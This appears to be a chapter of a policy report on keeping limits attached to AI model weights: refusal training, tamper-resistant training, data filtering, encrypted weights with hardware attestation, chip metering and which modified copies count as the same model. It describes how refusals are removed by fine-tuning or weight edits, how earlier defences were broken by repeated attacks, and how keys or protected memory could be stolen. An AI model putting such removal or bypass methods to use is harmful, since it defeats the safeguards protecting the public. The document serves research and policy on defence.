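| Tool permission: whoever runs the harness | Lost | Lost | Usually the customer's choice | Owner decides, often with more tools for staff |
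| Credentials: the service that accepts them | Old access keys no longer protect the copy; outside services still check their own | Same as for theft | New operator controls access to the model; outside services still check their own | Owner can revoke or replace its own |
| Input and output filters: operator | Lost | Lost for downloaded copies, even if the developer publishes a filter | Contract may require them; whoever runs the model can remove them | Owner can keep, relax or remove them |
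| Logging: operator | Developer sees nothing | Developer sees only its own service | New operator holds the logs and may share them | Owner can keep full logs |
| Account suspension: provider | Lost | Works only at the host that imposes it | Reseller or new operator must cooperate | Owner can withdraw staff access |
| Shutdown: whoever controls the machines | Only the thief, or authorities who find the machines | Each holder separately | New operator, or the developer if it still hosts the model | Owner |
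| Who could restore the limits | Nobody, unless someone recovers every copy | Each holder, for its own copy | New operator, under pressure from contract or law | Owner |
| Can anyone recall the weights? | Not reliably | No | Contract may require deletion, but proof is difficult | Yes, if the owner has kept track of every copy |

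## Limits built into the weights

Someone who copies a model does not copy the filters, quotas and permissions around it, so a limit meant to apply to every copy has to be in the weights. Developers can put one there in three ways. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They can add training meant to make the refusals hard to remove, or to erase dangerous knowledge permanently. Or they can keep that knowledge out of the training data.

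A limit built into a model's weights has to hold in every environment and against any modification within a stated budget. No published method has met that standard for a highly capable model. Data filtering comes closest for some kinds of knowledge, and experiments allow a rough estimate of how much tampering it can withstand.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training starts after pretraining, when the model has already learned from text that included chemistry, virology and computer security. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on these pairs much as it trained on web text, until a refusal becomes the most likely continuation of such a request. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

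Refusal training scores only a model's answers, so a model that could explain how to make a toxin but declines gets the same score as one that never learned how. Nothing in the training therefore pushes the weights toward forgetting. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested how easily the model's refusals could be removed. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a nearly final version of the model further and rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost 0%, while its scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. One of their tests consists of long written questions about the stages of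 creating a biological threat. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score clearly reflected its willingness rather than its ability. After the team removed the refusals and trained the model on biology, it beat the experts' baseline of roughly 20%, though some of that gain came from the biology training.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Most people who want a model without refusals therefore don't have to fine-tune one themselves.

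### Training against tampering

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge itself. The developer prepares a "forget set" of documents on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of documents on everything the model should still understand. Each layer of the model represents a passage as a long list of numbers. Unlearning changes the weights so that these numbers become close to random noise for passages in the forget set and stay roughly the same for passages in the retain set. If this works, the model does no better than guessing on questions about the dangerous subject. The RepNoise method uses this idea to stop a model from answering harmful questions. Circuit breaking is similar but redirects the model's internal activity instead of turning it into noise.

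Another method, TAR, prepares the model for attacks by simulating them. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, announced that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of text. In each round, the training program simulates a fine-tuning attack on the current weights, measures how harmful the result is, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights and a(θ) for the weights after an attack a, the program minimises roughly

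average over a of L_harm(a(θ)) + λ · L_keep(θ),

where L_harm is large when the attack has worked, L_keep is large when the model has lost useful abilities, and λ sets the balance between them.

An artifact bound concerns the worst result among all the modifications that a holder of the weights has the resources to make. TAR instead minimises an average over the attacks its developers thought to include. That average can be very low even if one attack, perhaps one they left out, works perfectly.

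A third method, SEAM, tries to make hostile fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples (the direction in which that error grows fastest) and g_b the gradient of its error on ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size η to get better at the harmful examples changes the weights by −η·g_h. The error on ordinary examples then changes by about

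−η (g_b · g_h).

SEAM trains the weights until the gradients for harmful requests and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. An attacker who then follows the gradient to make the model more willing to help with harmful requests also makes it worse at ordinary tasks. The gradients are an accurate guide to this effect only for small steps near the original weights, and an attacker who changes the weights without following a gradient can avoid it.

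### Why the early tests were too optimistic

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google repeated the tests that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had run on their own methods. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code always presented the examples in the same order. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings they tried, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

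The test of TAR used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in biological attacks. The protected model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks on this model failed completely and the third raised its score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the original model's score before TAR.

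The original figures fell within the range of the repeated runs, so they were not wrong. But an attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best run. An attack that works one time in five will fail in most single tests, yet it has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries.

Averages hide the same problem. The TAR paper's main table reports the mean result across 28 attacks, but 20 of them used the same method on the same data with different settings.

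More worryingly, the "unlearned" knowledge was probably still in the weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on the retain set, the biology it was supposed to keep, and its score on the forbidden questions largely recovered. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to bring back much of the harmful behaviour. Harmless text can't teach a model facts it doesn't contain, so these facts had presumably been in the weights all along. Even without an attack, an earlier version of TAR scored over 45% when the researchers put the questions in a chat format and graded the full written answers, compared with 25% in the standard question format.

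Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make claims more like the ratings for household safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers understand that the safe can still be opened, and they can decide whether 15 minutes is enough.

A more recent project, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), searches for the strongest attack instead of accepting the first. For its main comparison, the team tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, searching over 40 settings each time. It scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its previous score on a general knowledge test, because careless fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to everything but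 is useless. Without this condition, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% as its apparent harmfulness rose.

The strongest attack pushed harmfulness above 0.74 in all 21 models, including five with extra training against tampering or jailbreaks. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the same model without it, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, against 0.45 for the original. Larger size did not help either. In smaller trials, harmfulness reached 0.88 for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.93 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

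Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more harmful, so a business that adapts a model to its own documents could accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

The defences did work against some weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data and tuned the defences for that attack. One defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, all the tuned defences left scores of at least 0.82. Such defences could still be useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, because the company can limit the number of steps and screen the data, but it can't impose those limits on someone who has stolen the weights.

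Fine-tuning may not be necessary. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used a known weight edit that suppresses refusals without further training. They applied it to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and to versions of the same model that they had protected with SEAM and TAR. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each version answered before and after the edit.

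| Set of harmful requests | No extra protection | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

They counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked, which somewhat overstates the attack's success. But ten variants, chosen in advance using other requests, kept about 85% of the effect on average. TAR held up much better than SEAM, though it is hard to tell by how much, because elsewhere the paper gives TAR's result on HarmBench under the full search as 77%, not 33%. The team also proposes a defence against this kind of edit, which reduces the success rates by 10 to 20%.

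These attacks all work because the model learned the dangerous material in pretraining and later training only made it harder to reach.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from learning the material at all. They had a language model extract a list of 6,178 technical terms from thousands of papers related to biological threats. A simple program then searched the training data for documents with at least two of the terms. Nearly 92% of the pretraining documents had fewer than two and went straight into training.

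The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the final stage of training to a classifier, a small model that the team had trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples. This kept some of the harmless ones, so the filter removed about 5% of documents at this stage instead of 9%. Even when the team used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

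The team then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered data. They compared the models on WMDP-Bio, a test on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. To reduce this flaw, they first removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%. That is still above the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because the model could rule out some options without knowledge of the subject. In a harder format that never presents the options side by side, filtering cut the score from 36% to 24%, about chance. The average on general benchmarks fell from 56.1% to 55.5% with the strict filter and rose to 57.9% with the milder one, so filtering did little or no harm to general performance.

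The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the biothreat papers, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens and close to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. The filtered models therefore pass the test that TAR and RepNoise failed, which is good evidence that the knowledge really was missing.

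The model can still use the information if someone supplies it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, like the unfiltered one, even though the filtered models had not learned these facts. Adding circuit breaking made the models bad at using the abstracts, but an attacker who combined fine-tuning with the abstracts defeated every defence the team tested.

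How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. Here it added little, because the team designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which a person can use without a model. But a much stronger model might combine a hundred papers into a working procedure that the person couldn't have found alone. The experiment did not test this, and filtering may well offer less protection as models get better at research.

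The same weakness can be useful when a model stays on its developer's servers. The developer could train the model without the dangerous material and keep that material in a separate database that only trusted users can search. A thief who took the weights but not the database would get a model without the dangerous knowledge and would have to collect the documents himself.

How well filtering works also seems to depend on how thorough it is. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the pretraining data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that did not have this reduction, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because important facts tend to appear in many documents and a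 model can learn them from the half that remains. No one has found an easy substitute for thorough filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores.

### What removal costs

A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6PD,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Running the model on a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. *Deep Ignorance* gives P = 6.86 × 10⁹. Pretraining on 550 billion tokens therefore took about

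6 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.50 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.26 × 10²² operations,

and the longest fine-tuning attack took about

6 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The safeguard withstood an attack that used about 0.055% as much computing as pretraining. This is the ratio of attack tokens to pretraining tokens, since the number of parameters cancels out. O'Brien and colleagues measured the computing their pretraining actually used at 8.32PD, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. This includes overhead, mainly from repeating some calculations to save memory. If the attacker avoided this overhead, the share would be 0.04%.

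The attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. The earlier defences did far worse. According to Hossain and colleagues, the best of them withstood several hundred steps in independent tests, though their developers often reported thousands. At the batch size used in *Deep Ignorance*, 500 steps would use about 16 million tokens, or 0.003% of the pretraining compute.

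The safeguard was still working when the researchers stopped at 0.055%, so this particular attack would need more than that to break it. A better attack might need less, and one that also supplies the documents already does. A successful attack puts an upper bound on what removal really requires, the r of the earlier definition. A lower bound is much harder to establish, because a failed attack only rules out that attack at the amount tried.

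Computing is also only part of an attacker's budget. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more, and they expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts. A dataset of dangerous instructions could be harder to put together than one of published papers. But AI might make the data cheaper too. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to plant errors in laboratory protocols for their model to practise finding, so they didn't have to pay an expert to write each training example.

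No experiment supports applying the percentage to larger models. If the same share held, an attack on a model that cost $100 million to pretrain would cost $55,000 in computing. But larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they might need a smaller share to recover the knowledge, and they might also learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list the second possibility as an open problem.

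Only one person has to pay to remove a safeguard, because that person can publish the modified weights for everyone else to download for free. If removal costs r and N people use the modified model, the cost per user is r/N. A $50,000 cost might deter a lone amateur, but it wouldn't deter a government or a hobbyist group that shares its work, and the amateur can then use their version.

The difficulty of removing a limit also matters little if a comparable open-weight model without a filter already exists, because a would-be attacker will use that one. OpenAI relied on this argument when it released gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology evaluations, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that, under this reasoning, a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than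 the last, could eventually reach a very dangerous level without any single developer making a big difference.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them sufficiently laborious.

### Which abilities a filter can remove

Filtering works best for knowledge that consists of precise facts and appears in a small, recognisable part of the training data. Much of the specialised knowledge behind biological weapons fits this description. A model can't easily work out the properties of a particular virus from novels and tax advice. The developer can also remove quite a lot of virology without affecting most customers, who will never ask about it.

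Casper and colleagues find that training data filters have produced more durable safeguards when they covered whole domains of science or engineering than when they covered niche topics. They also warn that models sometimes infer facts from scattered hints, so a model could gain a dangerous ability from documents that each look harmless.

Filtering training data has been much less successful against bad behaviour. Other teams removed toxic and harmful text and found that their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues attacked one of these filtered models and found that it wasn't consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaviour. They suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. A model needs exact information to help with a pathogen, but hardly any to be insulting or to agree to a request it should refuse.

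General skills are the hardest to limit, and those used in cyberattacks are the most important example. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, find mistakes in it, write programs, use tools and keep going when something fails. Programmers who fix bugs and security teams need the same skills, and AI developers work hard to improve them because customers pay for them. Filtering published exploits and descriptions of past attacks out of the training data might slow down an unskilled attacker, but it would leave most of the ability in place. It would also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which needed an open-weight model to analyse the logs of an attack on its systems.

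OpenAI got a similar result when it tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 security puzzles, with access to a command line and the web. Its score on professional-level puzzles improved slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model they tested scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools, or giving up on promising approaches too early, much more than from gaps in security knowledge.

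This was reassuring about gpt-oss in 2025, but discouraging about filtering. If a lack of general competence limits a model's hacking ability, a developer who improves its general competence will also make it better at hacking, even without adding any documents about security. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work here, because offensive and defensive skills are closely intertwined. Still, it is hard to see what a developer would filter out, since few customers would want a model that couldn't write or debug software, even though it would probably be safe in this respect.

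### Testing the most dangerous version

The OpenAI study comes closer in form to an artifact bound than any of the safeguards do. Wallace and colleagues tried to build the most dangerous version of the released model that an attacker could make, rather than testing how the model behaves as released. They assumed that the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. The limit b was OpenAI's own "High" level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

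In OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one evaluation and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity either.

The claim has the right form, with a stated budget, a stated limit and an attempt to find the worst case. But the model stayed below the limit mostly because it wasn't capable enough, and repeating the test wouldn't make a much stronger model stay below it. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

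The search for the worst case was also incomplete. The researchers used fairly small training sets and simple scaffolding, and didn't try to restore the filtered documents through additional pretraining. A better harness alone could make a large difference, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed for games. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, although it published enough about its methods and their weaknesses for readers to take that into account.

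Few developers publish anything comparable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no sign in public disclosures that the leading open-weight developers thoroughly tested their models after removing the safeguards. Without such a test, an outsider who reads that a model is safe cannot tell whether it is incapable of harmful tasks or only refuses to do them.

### No limit on the number of copies

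Refusals, unlearning and filtering affect what one running copy of a model can do, but not how many copies run. A copy also has no reliable way to detect the others. Casper and colleagues reported more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b per month from Hugging Face, and one download is enough to run any number of copies.

The number of copies hardly matters for some dangers. If a model has no useful knowledge of pathogens, a thousand copies probably won't have much more. But fraud, spam and automated break-ins do more damage as the number of copies grows, even if each copy is only moderately skilled. If each instance can run s scams per day and the holder has n instances, the total is ns, and training can at best lower s. An artifact bound must hold in every environment, including one with a very large n, so the weights alone can't limit the total unless s is zero. Limiting n requires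 hardware that blocks the model file from running.

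## Tying the weights to approved hardware

A developer can stop most people who copy a model from using it by encrypting the weights and giving the key only to machines that meet its conditions. Legitimate users keep all of the model's abilities, whereas they might lose some after data filtering. The developer can also limit how many copies run by limiting how many machines get a key, which training can't do.

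Companies already sell models this way. The protection is strong against someone who breaks in over the internet but much weaker against someone with physical access to the machine.

### How an encrypted model runs

Encryption normally protects a file only while it is stored on a disk or sent over a network. A computer has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and on an ordinary server an administrator could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor and its memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) explain in *C8s*, which describes their company's system, that the processor encrypts this memory with keys that the software running the rest of the machine never receives.

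The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a reference design for running proprietary models in a customer's own data centre. With some details that Asad and colleagues add, the process is as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer, along with the software that will run them.
2. When the machine starts, its processor calculates a hash of that software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters any part of it.
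3. The processor puts the hash in a report and signs it with a private key that a chain of certificates links to the manufacturer. The graphics chip, which does most of the model's calculations, confirms that it is running in protected mode. Engineers call this remote attestation.
4. A key-release service checks the signatures and compares the hash with the values that the developer has approved. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key.
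5. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and starts answering requests.

The extra work slows the model down very little. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, puts the overhead below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

Google sells its Gemini models in this form. According to Google Cloud, the customer buys a certified Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips and gives Google its identification details, and a Google technician visits to install the software. If the server loses contact with Google for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the protected part of the machine shuts down until the connection is restored. In May 2026, NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini 3.0 on newer Dell servers and said SpaceXAI would also offer its latest models on customers' premises.

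### A filter the customer cannot remove

The hash covers all the software that the developer packages with the weights, and this could include a filter. Let s be the software on the customer's machine, h(s) its hash and A the set of hashes that the developer has approved. The service releases the key only if the signatures are genuine and

h(s) ∈ A.

A customer who deletes the filter changes s, so the machine no longer gets the key. Attestation could therefore keep some infrastructure limits in force in another company's data centre, as long as the hardware protection holds. NVIDIA's design lets the developer define the approved software, though NVIDIA promotes the design as a way to protect trade secrets and customers' data.

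Monitoring, however, gets harder. In NVIDIA's design, the developer sees neither the inputs nor the outputs, and the customer decides what to log. The developer could withhold the key from a customer who abuses the model, but it might never find out about the abuse. It also couldn't look for the large number of questions that often reveals distillation. Asad and colleagues explicitly say their hardware protections don't cover copying a model by repeatedly questioning it. A quota inside the approved software might slow this copying.

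### Location, connections and metering

Other proposals build limits into the chips themselves, whatever model they run. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues for hard caps on the computing that goes into AI. The chapter *How to not build AGI* describes chip controls that could help enforce these caps. The "governor", his term for whoever sets the limits, would by default be the company that sells the chips. Several parties could also share the role, in which case a chip would need signed permission from a certain number of them.

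A governor can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip's distance d satisfies

d ≤ ct / 2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer, so a smuggled chip can't pass as a local one by delaying its answers. It could do so if someone extracted its private key and put it in a device near the governor's station. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this the main security issue. One remedy it discusses is to enclose the AI chip and a separate secure processor in a tamper-proof case that could destroy the chip if someone broke in. It estimates one to two years for development and another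 year to mass-produce the devices and retrofit existing chips.

Aguirre also suggests giving each chip a list of other chips it may connect to. This would cap the size of a cluster, which matters most for training.

Metering would affect someone running a model more directly. The governor would license a certain amount of computing, after which the chip would need new permission. If a licence covers F operations and a model with P parameters needs about 2P operations per token, the holder can process

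F / 2P tokens

before asking again. For a model with a trillion parameters, a licence for 10¹⁸ operations covers about 500,000 tokens. The governor could turn the model off by refusing to renew the licence. Smaller licences would make this faster, but a lost connection would also stop honest users sooner.

Aguirre believes that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of his plan. His precedents include IBM and Intel processors with features that the maker can unlock later, and Apple's remote locking of stolen devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that NVIDIA's H100 chips already count operations and could be adapted for metering, but cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and no working prototypes. Apple's lock is also a weak precedent for chips held by a hostile government, which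 is far more likely than a phone thief to have a semiconductor laboratory.

| Control | What it limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights with attestation and key release | Which machines and software can run the model | On sale |
| Regular contact with the developer | How long a disconnected machine keeps running | On sale in Google's product |
| Metered computing | How much work a chip does before it needs new permission | Proposal; some chips have counters that could support it |
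| Location check | Where a chip may work | Proposal; the H100's security hardware could support it |
| Approved connections | How many chips can work together | Proposal |
| Speed limit | How fast a model may run | Proposal |

Unlike encryption, which limits the use of a particular file, these controls would limit the use of particular chips. A metered chip would count the operations of even a stolen, unencrypted model, but the thief could run that model on a chip without a meter.

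### Custody of the keys

When the weights are encrypted, a thief can't use a copy of the file without the key. The developer therefore has to protect the keys and rely on the chips that receive them, rather than prevent every copy from leaking.

In terms of the earlier definition, the cost r of getting past the limit becomes the price of the cheapest way in:

r = min(r_key, r_chip, r_memory, r_source).

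Here r_key is the cost of stealing a key, r_chip the cost of impersonating an approved machine, r_memory the cost of extracting the weights from a running one, and r_source the cost of stealing an unencrypted copy from the developer. A developer that spends heavily on three of these and neglects the fourth gains very little. As with trained safeguards, only the first attacker has to incur r. Once that attacker publishes the decrypted weights, withdrawing keys no longer helps because the published copy works without one.

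Keys are also much easier to smuggle out than weights. Even with outbound traffic capped at 1 megabit per second, a typical 256-bit key would get through in about a quarter of a millisecond. Someone who has already copied the encrypted file from a customer needs only the key. Limits on outbound traffic still help protect unencrypted weights at the developer's site, but the key-release service needs its own defences.

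*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two more radical ways to tie a model to hardware. One makes the calculation depend on the tiny physical irregularities of a particular chip, so the weights work properly only on that chip. The other builds the weights permanently into the silicon. This leaves no ordinary file to steal, though the developer would presumably have to make new chips to update the model.

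### Remote thieves, customers and states

Encryption works best against a thief who comes in over the network. Even with administrator access to the server, the thief would find encrypted files on disk and encrypted data in memory. If Mistral's early customer had received the model this way, the employee who leaked it would probably have had nothing useful to post.

Even if the weights are tied to approved hardware, a thief may find an easier target. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* does not cover flaws in the software that runs inside the protected environment or a compromised administrator of the key-release service. The developer's own training cluster is another target. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that current efforts focus mainly on protecting models while they run, although training involves equally sensitive material. The experts they consulted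 ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

A customer who owns the machine already has physical access to it. Research from 2024 and 2025 showed that current protected memory does not withstand an attacker with physical access to the running machine, as Asad and colleagues acknowledge. Intel (2025) responded to the latest of these findings by repeating that its products are not designed to stop such attacks, and NVIDIA also treats them as out of scope. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes this as a trade-off in which the industry has accepted less physical protection in return for very low overhead.

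That trade-off makes sense in a public cloud, where the machines belong to a large company that would lose its business if customers caught it attacking them. With an on-premises licence, the developer is trying to keep the weights from the customer, who has the machine in their own building. Google's certified hardware and constant connection should prevent casual copying, but the customer still has physical access to the machine.

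*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests having a third party certify the site and the hardware, with sensors to detect intruders. The developer would still need to know that it was dealing with the certified machine, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that standard attestation doesn't reveal where a machine physically is. Gekker and colleagues also want engineers to develop a "secure weight module", dedicated tamper-resistant hardware that their experts ranked eighth in importance.

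How much this weakness matters depends on the customer. A bank that attacked its own server to steal a model it can already use would risk a lawsuit and the loss of its licence. A front company for an intelligence agency would have much less to lose.

A state that makes its own chips can't decrypt the weights just by making more, but it has the money and laboratories to attack an approved machine, which it could buy or seize. If the attack succeeded, it could run the decrypted weights on its own chips without meters, location checks or any other control it didn't want. The scheme also relies on the chip manufacturer and the key-release service being honest, so a state with legal power over either one might not need a laboratory. It could order the company to approve a false report or hand over a key.

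Aguirre proposes an international agreement, which is practical because the chip supply chain is very concentrated. ASML alone makes the machines needed to etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips. This gives governments a good deal of leverage today, but not over a state that builds its own supply chain.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that inspectors at first have continuing physical access to the chips while the participating countries develop tamper-resistant controls. Governments would have to find existing chips and track new ones, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility.

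This threshold might work for large-scale training, but someone could still run stolen weights while staying under it. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each have 1,280 gigabytes together, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. A chip limit strict enough to prevent this would affect many small companies and university laboratories.

### Licences and open releases

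Hardware binding suits resale and on-premises licences because the developer knows its customers and can require each one to request a key. Gekker and colleagues expect it to let companies with closed models use hardware they don't own without losing control of the weights. It also makes ending a licence more effective, because the developer can refuse to release the key again instead of trusting a certificate of deletion. The customer's encrypted copies then become useless once the machine has shut down.

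This is harder when a customer wants no outside connection, as some governments do. Sambi (2026) writes in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that Google supplies the hardware for its disconnected version, while connected customers can use their own. Without a connection, Google can't stop the model by withholding a signal, so it would need an expiry date in the software or someone to collect the machine. Resellers can offer both versions, and the cloud company Cirrascale advertises Gemini in both.

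The same approach might eventually work for much smaller machines. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using security hardware like that in phones and laptops to tie a licensed copy of a model to one device. A developer would then have to rely on the protection in millions of devices that their owners possess.

An ordinary open-weight release can't work this way. If the developer gives everyone the key, the encryption protects nothing. If it gives the key only to machines with approved software, people can't freely inspect the weights, edit them or move them to other hardware, and the release is no longer open in the usual sense. A developer could offer fine-tuning inside the protected environment, but it would then decide which kinds to allow.

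A developer cannot encrypt copies that people have already downloaded. Chip controls could still affect those copies, since a metered chip would count an open-weight model's operations like any others. But many open-weight models run on ordinary computers, so to control them this way, a government would have to put meters in consumer hardware as well.

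## Which copies and modified versions count as the same model

Someone who has unencrypted weights can shrink them, retrain them or blend them with another model's, then publish the result under a new name. For a legal limit to apply to the model itself, lawmakers must decide which of these versions it covers and who is responsible for each one. So far they have mostly decided this by counting computing operations. Operations are fairly easy to count, but removing a safeguard takes very few of them, and a rival can copy a model's abilities without having its weights.

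### From an exact copy to a distilled model

An exact copy is easy to recognise because it has the same hash as the original. But even saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash, so a list of forbidden hashes would catch only unaltered files.

Compression can change nearly every weight and still leave the model much the same. In quantisation, the most common method, software rounds each weight to fit in, say, 4 bits instead of 16. Few people would call the result a new model. Pruning, which deletes parts of the model, is less clear-cut because it can remove so much that little of the original ability remains.

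People who fine-tune a model often publish only an adapter, a small file of corrections that software adds to the original weights. For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a typical adapter might store two thin blocks of 4,096 × 16 numbers, which the software multiplies together to get the correction. Those two blocks hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the original block. An adapter that removes refusals contains none of the original weights and does nothing without them, so a law that covered only copies of the model would not apply to it.

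A merge has two parents. In the simplest kind, the new weights are a weighted average,

w_m = αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂,

where α sets the share of the first parent. This takes almost no computing. It works best when both parents are fine-tuned versions of the same original, so a merge may descend from one company's model through the work of two others.

Distillation is the hardest case because the new model (the student) has no weights copied from the model it learned from (the teacher). The student starts from its own weights or from somebody else's open model.

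### Three tests of sameness

A regulator could go by descent and count w′ as a version of w if someone made w′ by starting from w. This rule handles the first four cases but misses distilled models, however dangerous they are. It would also unnecessarily cover a small email-sorting program that can't do anything dangerous, if someone made it by pruning a dangerous leading model.

Behaviour is another possible test. The regulator gives both models the same prompts and measures how often they agree:

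S(w, w′) = average over prompts x of agreement(w(x), w′(x)).

Whether two models appear to be the same depends heavily on the prompts used to compare them. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns weapons, a version that differs from the original only on those prompts will agree with it on 99.99% of prompts. A model without refusals could therefore pass as the certified one. Conversely, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have identical weights, but someone who tested them through their public services with questions about hacking might take them for two models.

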